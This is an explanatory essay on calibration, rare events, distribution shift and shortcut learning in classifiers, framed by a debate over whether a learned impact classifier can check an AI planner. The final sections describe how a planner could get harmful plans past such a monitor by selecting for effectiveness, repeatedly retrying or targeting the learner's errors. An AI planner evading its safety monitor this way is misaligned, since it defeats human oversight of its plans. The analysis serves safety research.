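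Changing the reward can improve calibration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found the most overconfidence in models rewarded only for correctness, and good calibration in models whose reward included the Brier score (squared loss). Ma and colleagues rewarded the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, which cut Qwen3-8B's ECE from 43.5% to 12.8% without lowering accuracy. Calibration also depends on how the model states confidence before reinforcement learning begins. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models state only a few high confidence values and keep doing so throughout reinforcement learning, unless supervised training first teaches them to use the whole range.

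Commercial models vary widely. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 of them 200 four-choice questions, along with the probability that each answer was right. Guessing at random and always stating 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. The best two models scored 0.103 and the worst 0.367, and five did worse than the random guesser. (The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it isn't a pure measure of calibration.)

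Here, "a reasonable learner" has to mean a model trained with log loss or another proper loss, which gives its probability directly. A more capable model that has learned mainly to give correct answers may be less suitable until someone recalibrates it.

### Why a good average says little about rare events

None of these figures shows whether events given a 1% probability happen 1% of the time. In the running example, a program that gives every change a zero chance of being important has an ECE of only 0.109%, lower than anything Guo and colleagues measured, even after correction. The Brier score has the same problem. *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers* (2021) describes a dummy model that always outputs zero and scores an excellent 0.01 on a test set with one positive image in a hundred.

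Binning can also hide errors. Guo and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins, which would put every probability below 6.7% in one bin. For example, a predictor could have the effect of size backwards, giving big changes a 0.01% chance of being important and small ones 0.12%. If its average prediction equals the true average of 0.109%, its ECE is zero. Narrower bins would reveal the error, but Minderer and colleagues showed that bins with few cases inflate the measured error, and bins for rare events contain very few positives.

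Confirming a small probability takes a lot of data. Among 1,000 labeled big changes, an engineer should expect ten important ones but could easily see from four to 16. Measuring the 1% rate to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 40,000 labeled big changes. For small changes, where the rate is 0.01%, it takes about four million.

Studies that examine rare classes separately mostly find miscalibration, though not always in the same direction. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found much larger calibration errors for the positive class than for the negative class in networks that predict patients' conditions, and the gap held for every number of bins it used. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) found that two networks were underconfident about both common and rare species, while two others tended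 toward overconfidence on the rare ones. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) describes forecasts that pass the standard tests but are unreliable for extreme events.

Brier scores computed separately for positive and negative cases are harder to interpret. According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), Wallace and Dahabreh proposed these scores and showed that classifiers underestimate the probability of the rare class even when overall calibration looks good. But a perfectly calibrated prediction of 1% has a squared error of 0.98 on a positive case, and raising every prediction would improve the score on the positive cases. *Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) warns that the separate scores can mislead for this reason. Testing calibration within a group such as the big changes avoids the problem, because membership in the group doesn't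 depend on the outcome.

Temperature scaling may not help with rare events, because it pulls all probabilities toward 50%. With T = 2, a correct prediction of 1% becomes 9%. In a case study of a collaboration network, *Towards Reliable Rare Category Analysis on Graphs via Individual Calibration* (2023) found that temperature scaling worked well for the majority class but made calibration worse for the minority class. Platt scaling, an older method that shifts the scores as well as stretching them, can at least correct the average predicted probability.

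### Rebalanced training data

When events are rare, engineers often train on a more even mix of cases by dropping common examples or adding rare ones. An even mix removes the true base rate from the training data, as balancing against a shortcut does, so a learner that uses only size gives every big change a 50% probability. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* tested such corrections with logistic regression. The corrections did not improve the ranking of patients by risk, but they made the predicted risks much too high, especially for rarer conditions.

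The shift is easy to undo in principle. If the true rate is 1% and half the training data were positive, the engineer divides the predicted odds by 99, so 50% becomes 1% and 90% becomes 8.3%. Corrections are less reliable in practice. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) restored calibration in every case it measured by using held-out data to adjust the probabilities, but Carriero and colleagues (2025) could not always repair it in their simulations, according to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026). The problem is easy to overlook. None of the 71 empirical studies in that review of SMOTE, a popular way of generating artificial rare examples, reports a measure of calibration.

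*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* recommends weighting rare examples more heavily instead, and doing so raised the ECE only from 5.2% to 5.8%. That result comes from ensembles of decision trees and may not carry over to networks. Under log loss, weighting the important big changes 99 times as heavily moves the best prediction from 1% to 50%, exactly as resampling does.

### From a probability to a check

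*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out a general rule of taking the action with the lowest expected cost. Under this rule, asking the operators is worthwhile when the probability of an important change exceeds the cost of a check divided by the cost of a miss. If that probability is 1%, a miss must cost more than 100 times as much as a check, or more than 200 times as much if checkers spot only half of the important changes they look at.

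Errors in the probability matter only when they put it on the wrong side of this threshold, and underestimates can then do far more harm than overestimates. Suppose a miss is 10,000 times as bad as having to make a check, so the threshold is 0.01%. A learner that rates big changes at 0.3% instead of the correct 1% still checks all of them. One that rates them at 0.005% checks none, and the expected loss from each skipped check is 100 times the effort saved. An overestimate wastes at most one check per change. When the stakes are high, a rough probability is therefore good enough as long as it isn't far too low.

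That reasoning assumes that the system can buy as many checks as it wants at a fixed price.

### Ten checkers and a thousand changes

Yudkowsky's main practical objection in the exchange on Arbital was that the learned probabilities would not be good enough to act on. He imagined a team of ten people who can each do four detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day without getting sloppy. He argued that if the system flags a catastrophic act but ranks it 1,000th among the acts to check, the team won't check it, and it will slip through if the system is allowed to do anything at all. He expected any procedure strict enough to catch the disasters to raise a huge number of false alarms, because the system would not contain the information needed to tell disasters from harmless acts.

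The base-rate guess fits this description. Suppose the system proposes 1,000 big changes a day, ten of them important, and each gets a score of 1%. If a miss is worse than having to do 100 checks, the team should check every change under the rule, but it can do only 10 × 44 = 440 checks. Since the scores are all the same, the team might as well pick at random. On average it catches 4.4 important changes and misses 5.6, and it catches all ten on about one day in 4,000. If the quick checks spot only half of the important changes they cover, the team catches 2.4 on average.

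The probabilities in this example are perfectly calibrated but lack discrimination, the ability to rank important cases above unimportant ones. Researchers usually measure discrimination with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The base-rate guess has an AUROC of 0.5 among the big changes and 0.91 over all changes. The overall figure looks good even though the guess gives the checkers no help in ranking the big changes they review.

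A learner with some further information does much better. The learner that singled out 20 chemical changes, nine of them important, is also calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.94 among the big changes. If the team checks all 20 and uses its other 420 checks on the remaining 980 changes, it catches 9.4 important changes on average.

Badly calibrated probabilities can also still rank cases usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. On the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its average stated chance was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Including only problems with high estimates probably exaggerated the overconfidence, since such a list favors overestimates. The estimates still ranked the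 problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more (23.5%), compared with 7.1% of the rest. With only nine successes these rates are uncertain, but someone with time for 17 attempts would have done well to choose problems by the model's ranking without relying on its stated probabilities.

With a fixed number of checks, only the ranking of the probabilities matters, so multiplying every probability by ten would send the same 440 changes to the checkers. Minderer and colleagues found something similar for image models that can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. In a typical pair, one vision transformer had an error rate 7.6 percentage points lower than the other and an expected calibration error 0.7 points higher. The more accurate model had the lower total loss at every penalty and rate of declining they tried.

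### Would a handmade measure do better?

Yudkowsky's objection shows that the fallback may be far less useful than a 1% probability suggests. But Christiano was comparing it with a system that measures impact separately, and that system flags the same 1,000 big changes and has the same ten checkers. If the size of those changes gives no further information about their importance, the team again catches 4.4 a day.

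A calibrated learner can't do worse than this on familiar data. Suppose its probabilities are calibrated among the big changes, and the team checks the 440 with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. The average probability for those 440 is at least the 1% average for all 1,000. Because calibration makes the average probability equal the actual frequency, the team catches at least 4.4 important changes on average, and more if the probabilities reflect anything about importance besides size. This is a better guarantee than the bound on average log loss, which does not by itself ensure a good ranking of the big changes.

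Both systems could also hold back any change that nobody has checked. An important change would then get through only if a checker missed it, but each system would hold back 560 big changes a day, about 554 of them harmless. Checking everything would take 23 people instead of ten. These numbers are also the same whether the system learned "big" from examples of objections or from a separate measure.

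The comparison is less favorable to the learner if the handmade measure gives size as a number. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 big changes are enormous and include five of the ten important ones. The measure puts those 100 first, so the team catches all five, plus an average of 1.9 from its other 340 checks, for a total of 6.9. A learner that can only tell big from small still averages 4.4. To match the measure, it has to learn degrees of size. That is a stronger assumption than Christiano's first premise as he stated it, though a natural one for a learner that could have been taught the measure directly.

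## When does the fallback fail because the data have changed?

The comparison with a handmade measure assumed that the changes a system classifies in use come from the same source as those it trained on. In practice they may not, which researchers call a distribution shift. For a learner that can tell only big changes from small ones, a shift can alter the share of changes that are big, or how often changes of each size are important. The base-rate guess consists of those frequencies, so only the second kind of shift makes it wrong.

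### When only the share of big changes varies

Suppose big changes rise from 10% to 50% of all changes, while 1% of big changes and 0.01% of small ones are still important. The base-rate guess still gives both groups the right probability, so no other guess based on size can beat it. Its log loss rises from 0.0065 to 0.0285 nats per change, but only because big changes, which are harder to predict, are now more common. The log loss would be 0.0355 with the old constant guess of 0.109% and 0.0317 with the best new constant, 0.505%.

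When the data change, a guarantee about average loss fails more easily than calibration within each group, which survives a new mix of groups as long as the cases inside each group stay the same. The lopsided predictor, which rated every big change at only 0.2%, had a slightly lower average loss than the base-rate guess, but its loss becomes the higher of the two once big changes make up more than about 11% of cases.

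Trained networks can have trouble when the mix of examples changes, even if the feature that varies is unrelated to the label. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) describes a network that saw only people with black hair in training. When everyone in the test images had gray hair, the network assigned lower probabilities to its predictions. A network that has to work out the size of a change from raw data might fail in this way, although a lookup table with one entry for "big" and one for "small" can't.

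### When small changes start to matter

Suppose that 5% of the small changes that touch a factory's control software are important, and almost no other small changes are. In training, 0.2% of small changes touch this software, so small changes are important at the familiar rate of 0.01%. The system is then used for a new job in which 20% of small changes touch the software. Now 1% of small changes are important, the same rate as for big ones.

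| Guess | For a big change | For a small change | Average loss before | Average loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old base-rate guess | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0065 | 0.0886 |
| Old constant guess | 0.109% | 0.109% | 0.0085 | 0.0693 |
| New base-rate guess | 1% | 1% | 0.0151 | 0.0560 |

The fallback is now worse than ignoring size. Each important small change adds 9.2 nats of loss under the fallback's old base-rate guess, which gave small changes almost no chance of being important, and 6.8 under the old constant, which ignores size. But if big changes stay as they were, the fallback remains better than the old constant until about 0.1% of small changes are important, ten times the original rate.

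A learner that recognized control software would still predict accurately here. For it, only the mix of cases has changed, and its estimate of 5% for such changes is still right. But the same event breaks the correlation used by a learner that relies only on size. Christiano's learner lacks the features that define importance, so its predictions are vulnerable to more shifts than those of a learner that had them.

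If the system asks its operators about anything above 0.5%, then over a million changes it will ask about all 100,000 big ones and miss all 9,000 important small ones. A handmade rule that flags big changes misses the same 9,000. It does better than the system only if it counts a small edit with large consequences as a big change. Yudkowsky hoped that an understandable core of low impact would provide something like this.

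Engineers could easily correct the learner if they noticed the problem, since only one of its two numbers is wrong. A random sample of 300 small changes has a 95% chance of including at least one important change at the new rate, compared with 3% at the old rate. But a system that prompts only for big changes never collects such a sample, so its operators would have to check some small changes at random.

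### Chest X-rays at a new hospital

Medical imaging has many examples of such shifts, because hospitals differ in their patients, their equipment and the way they label images. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested both on new NIH images and on images from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

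The networks still ranked patients well. On the eight conditions that NIH and Stanford both label, the convolutional network's average AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. In Hanoi, on a somewhat different set of conditions, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, perhaps because the labels there were more accurate.

The thresholds transferred much less well. Chapagai and colleagues had set them on NIH data, where the convolutional network detected 42% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs). At Stanford it detected one case in 121, and its detection rate for enlarged hearts fell from 41% to 14%. The transformer detected no cases of edema there. The convolutional network's AUROC was still above 0.82 for both conditions, so it had kept most of its ability to tell patients with each condition from those without it.

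Edema was much more common in the Stanford images (17%) than in the NIH ones (2%), but that can't by itself explain the drop in the detection rate. The rate is the share of patients with edema whom the classifier detects, so it doesn't change just because more patients have edema. The Stanford patients with edema must have received lower scores than the NIH patients with edema. One possible reason is that the two sites defined the condition differently, since software extracted NIH's labels from written reports and radiologists assigned Stanford's directly.

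This result is fairly reassuring for Yudkowsky's ten checkers, who need only a good ranking. But a system that sends a query whenever a probability passes a fixed threshold could stop sending queries almost entirely after the data shift, with no sign of a problem in its output.

Recalibrating before deployment may not prevent this. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) tested two networks on X-rays from a hospital system they had not trained on, and their AUROC fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. Temperature scaling, fitted to the original data, barely changed their calibration error at the new site, and it made both networks more confident in their wrong answers under both conditions tested. Temperature scaling moves all confidences in the same direction, so the networks were probably underconfident on the original data, and correcting this raised their confidence at the new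 site, where it should have stayed lower.

### When the correlation disappears or reverses

The more reliable a shortcut was in training, the more harm it does when it fails. Suppose that two labels are equally common and a shortcut indicates the right one in a fraction λ of training cases. A learner that makes the base-rate guess gives that label a probability of λ. If the shortcut is right in only a fraction μ of new cases, the expected log loss is

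−μ ln λ − (1 − μ) ln(1 − λ).

Always answering 50% gives a loss of 0.69. The last column of the table shows how often the shortcut must be right in new data for the learner to get a lower loss.

| Right in training | Loss in training | Loss if right half the time | Loss if the link reverses | Must be right at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.33 | 66% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 1.20 | 2.08 | 73% |
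| 99% | 0.06 | 2.31 | 4.56 | 85% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 3.45 | 6.90 | 90% |

A shortcut that was right 99% of the time in training and 80% of the time in use still gives mostly correct answers. But its log loss is worse than a coin flip's, because the learner is too confident when it is wrong.

Some medical classifiers have relied on shortcuts that no doctor would use. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, describe two cases. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues found that a network trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays was using text markers printed on the images. In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that a network trained to detect pneumonia had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and that it did poorly at new hospitals. If pneumonia is more common among patients at some hospitals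 than at others, the network could guess from each hospital's base rate, but this would not work for a hospital that was not in its training data.

Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, have similar problems. Singla and colleagues found that CLIP, a general-purpose one, was highly susceptible to shortcuts when it classified images without further training. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) examined whether MedCLIP, a medical version, relied on chest drains, the type of X-ray machine and the patient's sex. Drains treat collapsed lungs, so a drain shows that a doctor has already made the diagnosis. A classifier that relies on drains would do worst on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. All the classifiers based on MedCLIP were miscalibrated to some degree. On one dataset, the classifier for collapsed lungs was overconfident, though slightly less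 so for patients with a drain. The differences between groups are hard to interpret because the number of positive cases also affected the results.

Among classifiers that have been directly tested in this way, filters for abusive text are the most similar to safety classifiers. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic comments that mentioned one of 17 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Chinese". It was right 90.1% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 74.9% when the identity term in each comment could be replaced with whichever term was most likely to cause an error. The Redwood project's contests suggest that monitors for lying or sycophancy are also vulnerable, since the classifiers usually learned other features of a passage instead.

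An error detector can also depend on a correlation that reverses in new data. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer, could reveal its errors. They measured how concentrated each map was on the chest. At NIH, among positive results in which the convolutional network was equally confident, more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to accompany wrong answers. In Hanoi, they were more likely to accompany right ones. An error detector that combined concentration with confidence, fitted at NIH, therefore did worse in Hanoi than one that used confidence alone. Confidence was still useful in Hanoi, where keeping only the more confident half of the network's positive results cut the share that were false alarms from 57% to 42%.

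Language models can learn a rule that fits the training data perfectly but fails on other data. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of solving a problem that breaks into smaller ones. A standard model writes all its working in one long text and can read all of it at every step. A recursive model solves each smaller problem in a separate text, with access only to the information that problem requires. On problems like those in training, the standard model eventually matched the recursive model but needed more examples. On problems whose working was only modestly longer, the standard model's accuracy collapsed, while the recursive model stayed accurate.

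The failure came from a shortcut in the training problems, where a value from an earlier step could equal the final answer by chance, so the standard model could learn to copy it. The researchers proved that such a model can be perfect on familiar problems and still fail when given one of the smaller problems by itself. The standard model could also have represented the correct rule, and ordinary learning theory requires little more than that. But when a simpler rule fits the training data equally well, low training loss gives no reason to prefer the correct one.

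### What shortcuts are worth before the data change

Removing every shortcut usually lowers accuracy as long as the data stay the same, because shortcuts carry real information. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, measured how much ordinary image classifiers depend on them. For each of 232 ImageNet categories, they took the five internal features of a network that contributed most to recognizing it. Crowd workers looked at the parts of the images that activated each feature and decided whether those parts belonged to the object. For 160 of the 1,160 features, the workers judged that they belonged to something else, such as another object or the background.

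Singla and Feizi then compared the effects of adding noise to those parts of the images and to the object. For drakes (male ducks), adding noise to any spurious feature lowered a standard network's accuracy by more than 40 percentage points, while adding it to any core feature lowered accuracy by less than 5. Across all the categories they studied, four standard networks depended about as much on the surroundings as on the objects. When Singla and colleagues extended the study to all 1,000 categories, workers judged 630 of 5,000 features to be spurious, including all five features in each of 15 categories.

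Some of these features are sensible evidence. A flame is a good sign that a matchstick is there, even when it is so bright that it hides the matchstick. A mountain is part of the object in the category "valley" but only a clue for the category "ski". The size of a change is not part of what makes it important, but someone who knew nothing else about the change would be right to consider it.

Khani and Liang showed that removing a shortcut can lower accuracy even when the core features fully determine the answer. Suppose the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the shortcut is s = z₁ + αz₂, for some number α. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many weights fit this example, and gradient descent in such models picks the ones with the smallest sum of squares. Without the shortcut, it gives the prediction 2z₁, which ignores z₂. With the shortcut, it gives z₁ + s, which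 equals

2z₁ + αz₂.

This is more accurate when α is between 0 and 4. The training data contain no information about z₂, so relying on the shortcut amounts to guessing z₂, and the guess may be good or bad. More data would make the guess unnecessary, and in their experiments on handwritten digits, the benefit of the shortcut shrank as the training set grew.

They also trained networks to tell from photographs whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, with and without information about earrings.

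| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the shortcut | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Whether to remove the shortcut depends on how far the data are likely to shift. From these figures, the network without it is more accurate on average once more than about 40% of the photographs show people who wear only one of the two, a modest increase from 32% in the original data. Someone who cares most about the worst-served group would remove the shortcut even if the data did not shift.

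Removing one shortcut can also increase reliance on another. When Khani and Liang removed information about hair color, the network relied more on earrings, and its accuracy on people who wore only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

Some of the accuracy lost by removing a shortcut can be recovered. Khani and Liang used the network that had the shortcut to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a second network on them without the shortcut. Its accuracy was 83.2%, almost as high as the original's. Singla and colleagues added noise to everything except the object during training and penalized sensitivity to the rest of the image. This raised accuracy by 12 percentage points on images with noisy surroundings and slightly on ordinary images. Both methods require knowing what the shortcut is or where the object is. Like balancing, they also require a core feature that the network can learn,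 which Christiano's learner lacks.

### What networks do with unfamiliar inputs

A network may also meet inputs unlike anything in its training data. Many researchers have found that networks make confident mistakes on such inputs, and a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues is often cited for finding that networks are poor at representing what they don't know. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a more orderly pattern, in which predictions drifted toward the best constant guess as inputs became less familiar. Under log loss, this guess gives each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. Networks often begin training with the same guess.

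Kang and colleagues tested networks on eight datasets, including photographs with added noise, sketches of familiar objects and product reviews by new users. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a small classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the main network's predictions tended to be to the constant guess.

They explain the drift by following a signal through the network. Each layer multiplies its input by weights and adds a bias term. Training tunes the weights to patterns in familiar inputs. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases determine most of the output. In the networks they examined, the biases alone gave almost exactly the best constant guess. Their proof covers only simplified networks, where the final bias matches the best constant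 guess only if labels occur in the same proportions among the examples closest to the boundary as they do overall.

This is close to what Christiano would want from a learner that meets something it can't understand, but it may not make the system cautious. When ten categories are equally common, a constant guess of 10% for each accurately reflects ignorance. In the running example, the constant guess is 0.109%, so a very strange big change could get a lower probability than the 1% given to an ordinary big change. A system that asks about anything above 0.5% would then let the strange change through without asking.

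Kang and colleagues suggest designing the task so that the constant guess leads to a cautious action. In one experiment, a network learned to predict its score for each option, with 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten categories, picking one blindly scores −3.5 points on average, so a network whose predictions drift toward the averages will decline. The network declined more often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier almost never declined and scored much lower on unfamiliar images. For the learner that predicts importance, asking is better on average only if a miss is more than about 900 times as bad as a question.

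The drift toward the constant guess also has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues made small changes to images of digits that were designed to cause errors, the predictions moved away from the constant guess, and the signals inside the network grew larger instead of shrinking. A network that estimated people's ages also gave higher ages as the researchers added speckled noise to the photographs. The researchers suspect it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

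The results on noisy faces suggest when to expect confident errors. If an unfamiliar input contains nothing the network recognizes, the prediction drifts toward the constant guess, but if it contains the shortcut, the network responds to the shortcut as usual. For example, a network that relies on backgrounds might confidently label a photograph of a boat on a lake as a waterbird. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) gives a theoretical reason why relying on the surroundings makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. When a familiar correlation reverses, the network's answers can reverse too. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* shows this for a network trained on faces in which gender was correlated with hair color.

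### Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on new data?

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong evidence that the better of two classifiers on familiar data is nearly always the better one on new data. Where this holds, engineers have less reason to worry about which features a classifier uses. The paper compared many models on photographs, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras. Accuracy on familiar data was strongly correlated with accuracy on new data across different types of network, amounts of data and lengths of training. The correlation was weaker for some artificially corrupted photographs and for tissue samples from different hospitals.

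Some researchers took this to mean that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice, but others found counterexamples. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, tested a more varied set of models and found other patterns on some real datasets, including cases where models that did better on familiar data did worse on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced this reversal by combining a shortcut with wrong training labels. On colored digits, accuracy on familiar and new data rose together when few labels were wrong, but one rose as the other fell when many were. On satellite images, the reversal disappeared when they stopped training before the network had memorized the wrong labels. Memorizing such exceptions can lead a network to use complex but unreliable features, as with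 the edge patterns in the compression experiments.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argued that averaging results over all new examples hides most of the failures from spurious correlations. They trained hundreds or thousands of models for each dataset and recorded which new examples each model got right. They then searched the new examples for a large subset on which the models that did best on familiar data did worst.

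Salaudeen and colleagues examined 1,800 models that learned to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from four collections, then tested them on a fifth. Over all 71,433 new images, the correlation between the models' accuracy on the original collections and their accuracy on the new one was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of those images, it was −0.60. They also found subsets with a negative correlation in two other tests, containing about half of the new examples for a classifier of toxic comments and only 6% for a set of drawings and photographs.

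A search over so many examples could find strange subsets by chance, so the search and the final measurement used different groups of models. The reversal also appeared, though less strongly, when the two groups used different types of network. The subsets were not simply the hardest examples, since the correlation on those was close to zero. Some subsets had recognizable traits. For example, the chest X-ray subset contained more patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs.

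Still, the researchers chose each subset because the better models did worse on it, and no hospital would see exactly that group of patients. A negative correlation also shows only that better models tend to do worse on the subset, and the largest subsets had a correlation of about −0.3. That is a weaker result than the one Marzyeh Ghassemi, who took part in the work, described in MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, where she said that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data.

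Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models that had not been trained specifically for these tasks. On the same subsets, the models' two accuracies were positively correlated, with coefficients between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers warn against taking this as evidence of robustness. Both sets of examples may have been new to the models, or the models may have seen both in training, since many of the datasets are public.

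Engineers can also estimate accuracy on new data without labels, for example from a model's confidence or how often several models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they failed on datasets whose groups combined a label with a strong shortcut. The five it tested on groups without a strong shortcut worked fairly well. These estimates are therefore least reliable where a shortcut is most likely to cause errors, and the best remedy is to label some of the new data and check the results for each group.

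### Plans chosen to look small

Nobody intends the shifts described so far, but Christiano was more worried about one caused by the system's own planning, as smarter agents propose cleverer plans. He noted on Arbital that these plans might be partly optimized to appear to have low impact.

Calibration can protect against this. If the learner's scores are calibrated across all the plans a planner considers, and the planner chooses among them only by score, then the chosen plans are important exactly as often as their scores indicate, so choosing plans with low scores does no harm by itself.

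The protection fails when the planner also selects for something correlated with importance. Suppose it searches a million small plans, 100 of which are important, and the learner correctly gives each plan a 0.01% chance of being important. The planner selects for effectiveness, and drastic plans are often effective, as with the self-replicating machines that would paint every car pink. If the 200 most effective small plans include 50 of the important ones, a planner that picks at random from those 200 will choose an important plan 25% of the time, while the learner still rates each at 0.01%.

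A more accurate learner helps, but the planner can make up for this by searching longer. If the learner wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand and its errors are independent, a planner that keeps proposing harmful plans will get one through within 1,000 attempts 63% of the time, and almost always within 10,000. The planner may also be able to target the learner's errors instead of relying on luck. The hard-core lemma implies that any hard concept has sets of cases on which simple rules do little better than chance, and a planner that understands more than the learner might be able to find them.

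The altered digits in Kang and colleagues' experiments are a small example of such a search. The digits were unfamiliar to the network, but its predictions did not move toward the constant guess because the digits were chosen for their effect on its output.

A handmade measure is under the same pressure, as Yudkowsky's examples of the hurricane and the unchanged death rate show, but he hoped people could foresee where a measure they understood would fail. He said he would be much less worried if a simple, trainable concept covered everything such a system shouldn't do, still allowed very useful actions, and did not produce strange edge cases under strong optimization. He thought that relying on a safety system that had generalized from labeled data in ways nobody fully understood would almost certainly lead to disaster.

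Operators could check the plans that the planner chooses and retrain the learner on the results. Failures are easier to find among these plans because the planner's selection concentrates them. If 25% of the chosen plans are important, a sample of 12 has a 97% chance of including at least one. But the checks have to happen before anyone carries out the plans, and after each round of retraining the chosen plans may exploit a different weakness. The operators also have to recognize the important plans. A plan chosen because a learner that predicts human answers rates it harmless may look harmless to humans as well, much as the robot's block looked as if it were in the slot.

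Christiano accepted part of this concern, agreeing that even those who want a system to learn its own measure of impact should think about what measure it might learn and how that measure would generalize. He added that the two of them might agree about what the final system would look like and differ only about which part of the work to emphasize.
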